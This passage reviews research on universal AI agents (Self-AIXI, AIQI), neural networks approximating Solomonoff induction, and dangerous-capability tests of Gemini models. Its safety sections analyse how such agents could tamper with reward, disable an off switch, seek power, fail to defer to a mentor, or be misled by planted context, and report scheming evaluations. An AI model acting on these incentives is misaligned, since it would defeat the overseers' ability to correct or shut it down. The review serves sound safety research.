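Catt and colleagues compared approximations of the two agents in five small domains, running each agent once for 10,000 steps per domain. Both learned a model of the environment and searched through 500 simulated futures before each action. For the later part of each simulation, the AIXI version used random actions, while the Self-AIXI version used its predictions of its own actions. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

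| Domain | AIXI version | Self-AIXI version |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction did better in the first three domains, and Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the other two. Each agent was run only once, so chance could account for some of the gaps. The AIXI version can also reach optimal performance in these domains with more data and computation, so the likely benefit of self-prediction is faster learning.

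The experiment does not test the theory closely. Both agents still planned by searching several steps ahead, which Self-AIXI is supposed to make unnecessary. Both also acted at random on a fifth of steps at first and less often later, for a total of about 200 random actions per run. Random actions can take an agent past the point where it would have stopped in the example above, so the results are little evidence of whether Self-AIXI would be sensible off-policy without random actions.

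### Is Self-AIXI safer than AIXI?

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI has some safety advantages. Its beliefs about the environment are separate from its beliefs about its own policy, so people can analyse the self-model on its own. Catt and colleagues expect this to make the agent easier to interpret and verify than one that mixes the two kinds of belief.

A separate self-model could be useful because an overseer could use it to predict what the agent would do in a given situation, then check the prediction against what the agent does. But the self-model learns only from the agent's past actions, and the stopping example shows how it can be badly wrong about situations the agent has avoided. An overseer would most want predictions about such situations, for instance what the agent would do if it gained control of its own off switch. Catt and colleagues did not inspect a self-model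 in their experiment.

They also concede that if the self-predictor is a black box instead of a Bayesian mixture, the agent loses both its theoretical guarantees and its interpretability. This is a large concession, because it means the safety argument does not apply to the version they most hope people will build. In the same paper, they recommend Self-AIXI as a way to exploit powerful sequence predictors such as large language models.

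An agent that matches AIXI's value also keeps most of AIXI's incentives. Suppose an agent could raise its value from 0.6 to 0.9 by tampering with its reward signal. If it kept refusing, it would fall short of AIXI by 0.3 each time, which the convergence theorem rules out in the long run. The same applies to disabling an off switch if that would bring more reward. The two agents may differ only where the difference loses almost no value. Self-AIXI also has no built-in reason to defer to people, since it maximises a reward it observes rather than a human utility it is unsure about.

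Before it converges, Self-AIXI might be less dangerous than AIXI. If it assigns a low probability to completing a harmful plan that brings reward only after several steps, it may pass up that plan, as it passes up the reward of 1 in the example. But it would pass up useful plans for the same reason, and designers could not rely on this effect, because the probability may rise as the agent learns.

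In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi reinterpret part of the Self-AIXI framework as a drive to increase empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its own future. They argue that such agents would seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward. The argument from reward is stronger because it follows directly from Catt's action rule. That rule has no separate term for empowerment, so the argument from curiosity depends on accepting their reinterpretation.

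### Later universal agents

Self-AIXI models itself, but it still treats its policy and its environment as independent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, which instead uses one universal distribution to predict actions and observations together. For some sequences of actions, this distribution fails to learn even an environment that repeats the agent's last action. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

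Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about the requirement that Self-AIXI's policy class contain the right policy, which they say reflective oracles make easy to meet. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, developed self-prediction for groups of agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict, so each can take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This allows forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment.

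Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree with Wyeth's earlier criticism that the 2023 proof relies on unjustified assumptions. They remove the other assumption, that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy, by making the agent act at random on a small, fixed share of steps. It then sometimes continues where it would have stopped, and finds out what it does next. Their proof still requires the agent's policy to be in the class it considers, and the result is weaker, because an agent that keeps acting at random can only come close to the best achievable value.

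They also introduce AIQI, the first universal agent that does not model its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. AIQI comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable value if the correct predictor is among those it considers. It has no world model or model of its own actions for an overseer to inspect, so it lacks the safety advantage that Catt and colleagues claim for Self-AIXI.

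Permanent random exploration brings back the danger that Cohen and colleagues identified. Kim and Lee's theorem guarantees that AIQI comes within 0.1 of the best value, with a discount factor of 0.9, only if it acts randomly on at most one step in 1,000. If AIQI explores at that rate and one of its four available actions is always fatal, it will destroy itself within 4,000 steps on average, even if it has correctly predicted that the action is worth nothing.

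## Can neural networks learn the prediction that the theory assumes?

AIXI, Inq, Mentee and Self-AIXI all rely on an environment mixture that no computer can calculate exactly. For anyone who wants to build something like them, the obvious substitute is a trained neural network. Catt coauthored four DeepMind papers from 2022 to 2024 that examine how close such networks come to the mixture. Each has ten to twelve authors, and none marks Catt as a lead contributor.

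### Which algorithms can a network learn?

Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data, so a network that imitates it must be able to learn many kinds of program. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956, sorts problems by the memory a program needs to solve them:

- Regular problems need only a fixed number of internal states. To check whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, a program only has to remember "even so far" or "odd so far".
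- Context-free problems need a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. To reverse a string, a program piles up the symbols and takes them off again, last one first.
- Context-sensitive problems need a tape of limited length on which every cell is accessible. To output a string twice, a program must start with the first symbol, which a stack would have buried at the bottom.
- Recursively enumerable problems need an unlimited tape. One example is recognising programs that eventually halt, which a computer can do by running them until they stop. Solomonoff induction needs this level.

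Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from the first three levels of that hierarchy. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500, so the test should separate networks that had learned the right algorithm from those that had only fitted their training examples. An architecture passed a task if its best run got at least 90% of the output right on the test strings.

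The table gives scores on four of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%. A recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory that lets it count. The Transformer is the design behind large language models.

| Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
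| Even number of 1s (regular) | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Output a string twice (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The plain RNN passed all four regular tasks and none of the harder ones. With a stack it also passed three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape it passed four of the seven context-sensitive ones as well. When Delétang and colleagues examined the stack network as it reversed strings, they found that it used the expected algorithm, adding symbols to the stack until the input ended and then removing them one by one.

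Transformers passed only two of the 15 tasks, even though they could fit the training data perfectly. More data did not help, probably because a Transformer labels each symbol with its position, and longer strings contain positions that were not in the training data.

These failures show only that this training did not find weights that solve the tasks, not that no such weights exist. The Transformers also had to answer without writing down intermediate steps. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) say in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that writing out a chain of thought moves Transformers towards universal computation. The 2022 scores are therefore a poor guide to current models that reason in writing before they answer.

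### Prediction as compression

The second paper measures prediction by compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, turns a message into a number between 0 and 1. Each symbol narrows the range in which the number can lie, multiplying its width by the probability that the predictor gave that symbol.

Suppose the predictor gave the three symbols of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The range shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. Each binary digit halves a range, so picking out a number in the final range takes about 6 digits. These 6 bits are the sum of 1, 2 and 3, the values of −log₂ p for the three symbols. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message. A receiver with the same predictor can reconstruct the ranges and read the message.

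The average of −log₂ p is the log loss, which developers minimise when they train a language model. A model that predicts better therefore also compresses better. No computable predictor compresses much better than Solomonoff induction, which needs at most ℓ more bits than a predictor whose program has ℓ bits, however long the data.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, compresses one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors, PNG is made for images and FLAC for audio.

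| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The numbers here come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla beats the standard compressors by either set of figures.

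The text result is the least surprising, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Images and speech are a better test of general prediction. Chinchilla had trained almost entirely on text, so it had to pick up their patterns from the 2,048 bytes it could see at a time. A small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. It compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

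The last row of the table counts the model because a receiver cannot decompress anything without it. If nobody counted the model, a program that contained the test data would look like a perfect predictor. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as the data. At its compression rate for text, it would beat LZMA2 only on collections larger than about 950 gigabytes. The sender could instead send only the training script and have the receiver train the same network while decoding, but Delétang and colleagues considered this impractical for models of this size.

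Researchers have since used compression to evaluate language models and choose training data. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites evidence that models that compress better tend to do better on other tasks.

### Learning to predict like a Bayesian

Chinchilla's results on images suggest that a network with fixed weights can adapt to new data as it reads. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) explains why training can produce this ability. In meta-learning, a network trains on sequences from many sources without being told which source produced each one.

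Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each training sequence comes from one coin, drawn at random. Among the sequences that start with heads, 82% have heads on the second flip too, so a network that minimises log loss must learn to predict 0.82 after seeing one head. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, though nobody has to program it into the network. Under the rule, the first head raises the probability of a heads-heavy coin to 0.9, so the probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

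In general, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the training sources, each weighted by how often it occurs. A network can match this mixture only if it has some memory of the sequence so far, some setting of its weights computes the mixture's predictions, and training finds that setting.

To test the last two conditions, Genewein and colleagues used sequences of bits in which the probability of a 1 changed abruptly at hidden moments. For some patterns of change, an exact Bayesian algorithm is known, so they could compare the networks with the optimum. The best training runs of nearly every architecture, including Transformers and LSTMs, came very close to it. But the networks had also learned the assumptions built into their training data, so their predictions were no longer optimal when the changes followed a different pattern. The networks also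 did worse on sequences longer than those in training.

The same ability could make a language model vulnerable. A model that infers from its context what kind of text it is reading can adapt to a new task, but an attacker can also mislead it by planting text in that context. Genewein and his coauthors think the adaptation and the vulnerability probably share a mechanism, though they tested only small networks on bits.

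### Training on random programs

If training on many sources gives a network the Bayesian mixture of those sources, then training on all computable sources should give it Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this by generating random programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, and training networks to predict the output. If coin flips determine each bit of the programs, the outputs follow Solomonoff's distribution by definition.

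Programs can run forever, so the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They proved that as the limits on program length, running time and output grow, along with the number of samples, the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's distribution. They also proved that the result stays universal if some programs are more likely than they would be under coin flips, as long as every program remains possible and a few technical conditions hold. Changing the distribution is useful because most random programs do nothing interesting, and a better choice gave 137 times as many interesting ones.

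These proofs are mainly about the data, so to conclude that a network converges to Solomonoff induction, we must also assume that the network can represent the distribution and that training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and say that, if they hold, the conclusion follows "tautologically".

Larger networks predicted the outputs better. The researchers used the lengths of the programs to calculate an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss, and every network's loss was below that bound. But the bound is loose, so a network could beat it and still be far from Solomonoff induction's true loss, which nobody can compute.

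A second experiment compared the networks with an optimal predictor. The data came from sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The optimal predictor for these sources is context tree weighting, which MC-AIXI-CTW uses to model its environment. The largest Transformer matched the optimal predictor, and the largest LSTM came close. However, the Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, where the LSTMs did best.

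Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better on the Chomsky tasks. The gain may have been small because random programs rarely resemble problems that people care about. The researchers point out that the books, code and conversations used to train language models resemble such problems more often.

### Do current models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues think frontier models roughly learn this prediction, but call the evidence preliminary. They argue that random programs alone cannot explain why networks do well on new inputs. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with every behaviour on inputs outside it, so the network or its training method must favour some behaviours from the start. One piece of evidence is a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a surprisingly large share of a wide network's possible weights compute functions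 that a much narrower network could also compute. This is a preference for simplicity, but nobody has shown that it extends to all short programs.

They also address an old objection to Solomonoff induction, that what counts as a short program depends on the choice of computer. Their version lets programs consult everything an observer already has, such as software and data on the internet. A rival predictor's total log loss can then be lower only by the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the observer lacks, plus a constant. Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes would therefore add almost nothing to the program length for an observer who already had a copy. But the theorem is about an ideal predictor and doesn't measure how close a real model comes to it.

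### From good predictions to good decisions

Even a network that is close to the ideal on average may be unsafe to plan with. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies an agent whose predictor has slightly higher log loss on its training data than the ideal mixture. The extra loss may occur mostly in environments, or after actions, that are rare in that data.

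These two kinds of rarity can multiply. Suppose an environment makes up one in 1,000 training episodes, and the data include a certain action in one of every 100 of those. If the predictor loses one bit after that action in that environment, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 bits. Suwandi proves that errors on this scale can occur in infinitely many computable environments, even under a single universal mixture. If the agent cannot yet tell which environment it is in, only the rarity of the action matters.

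Planning makes this worse because a planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and these can be actions whose reward the predictor overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices. One sequence of choices gives a reward a quarter of the time, but the predictor puts it at three-quarters. Every other sequence gives a reward half the time. With 20 choices, random training data would include the overestimated sequence about once in a million episodes, so the error would barely affect the average loss, but the planner would choose that sequence every time.

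Suwandi applies the analysis to agents like the one in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, which hand control to a mentor when their expected value falls too low. An agent with an approximate predictor may not defer when it should. Raising the threshold by a margin that covers the possible error prevents this, but the margin may have to be very large in situations that were rare in training. Even if the agent defers exactly when the ideal one would, it may act differently the rest of the time. In one example, neither agent defers, and the ideal one never fails while the approximate one always does.

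These are worst cases, and Suwandi does not show that trained networks make such errors. Still, they mean that a low average loss is not enough to establish that an agent built on a network has the theory's guarantees.

### Tests of deployed models

Catt has also worked on the safety of models in use. He is the third-listed author of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues describe a programme of tests and try it out on Google's Gemini models. The tests cover persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk. Phuong and colleagues found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

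Google's report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes tests in several of the same areas. The models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. As agents, they were not close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that outside testers found a later model about as capable of scheming as other models, but not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the results don't show how risky current models are.
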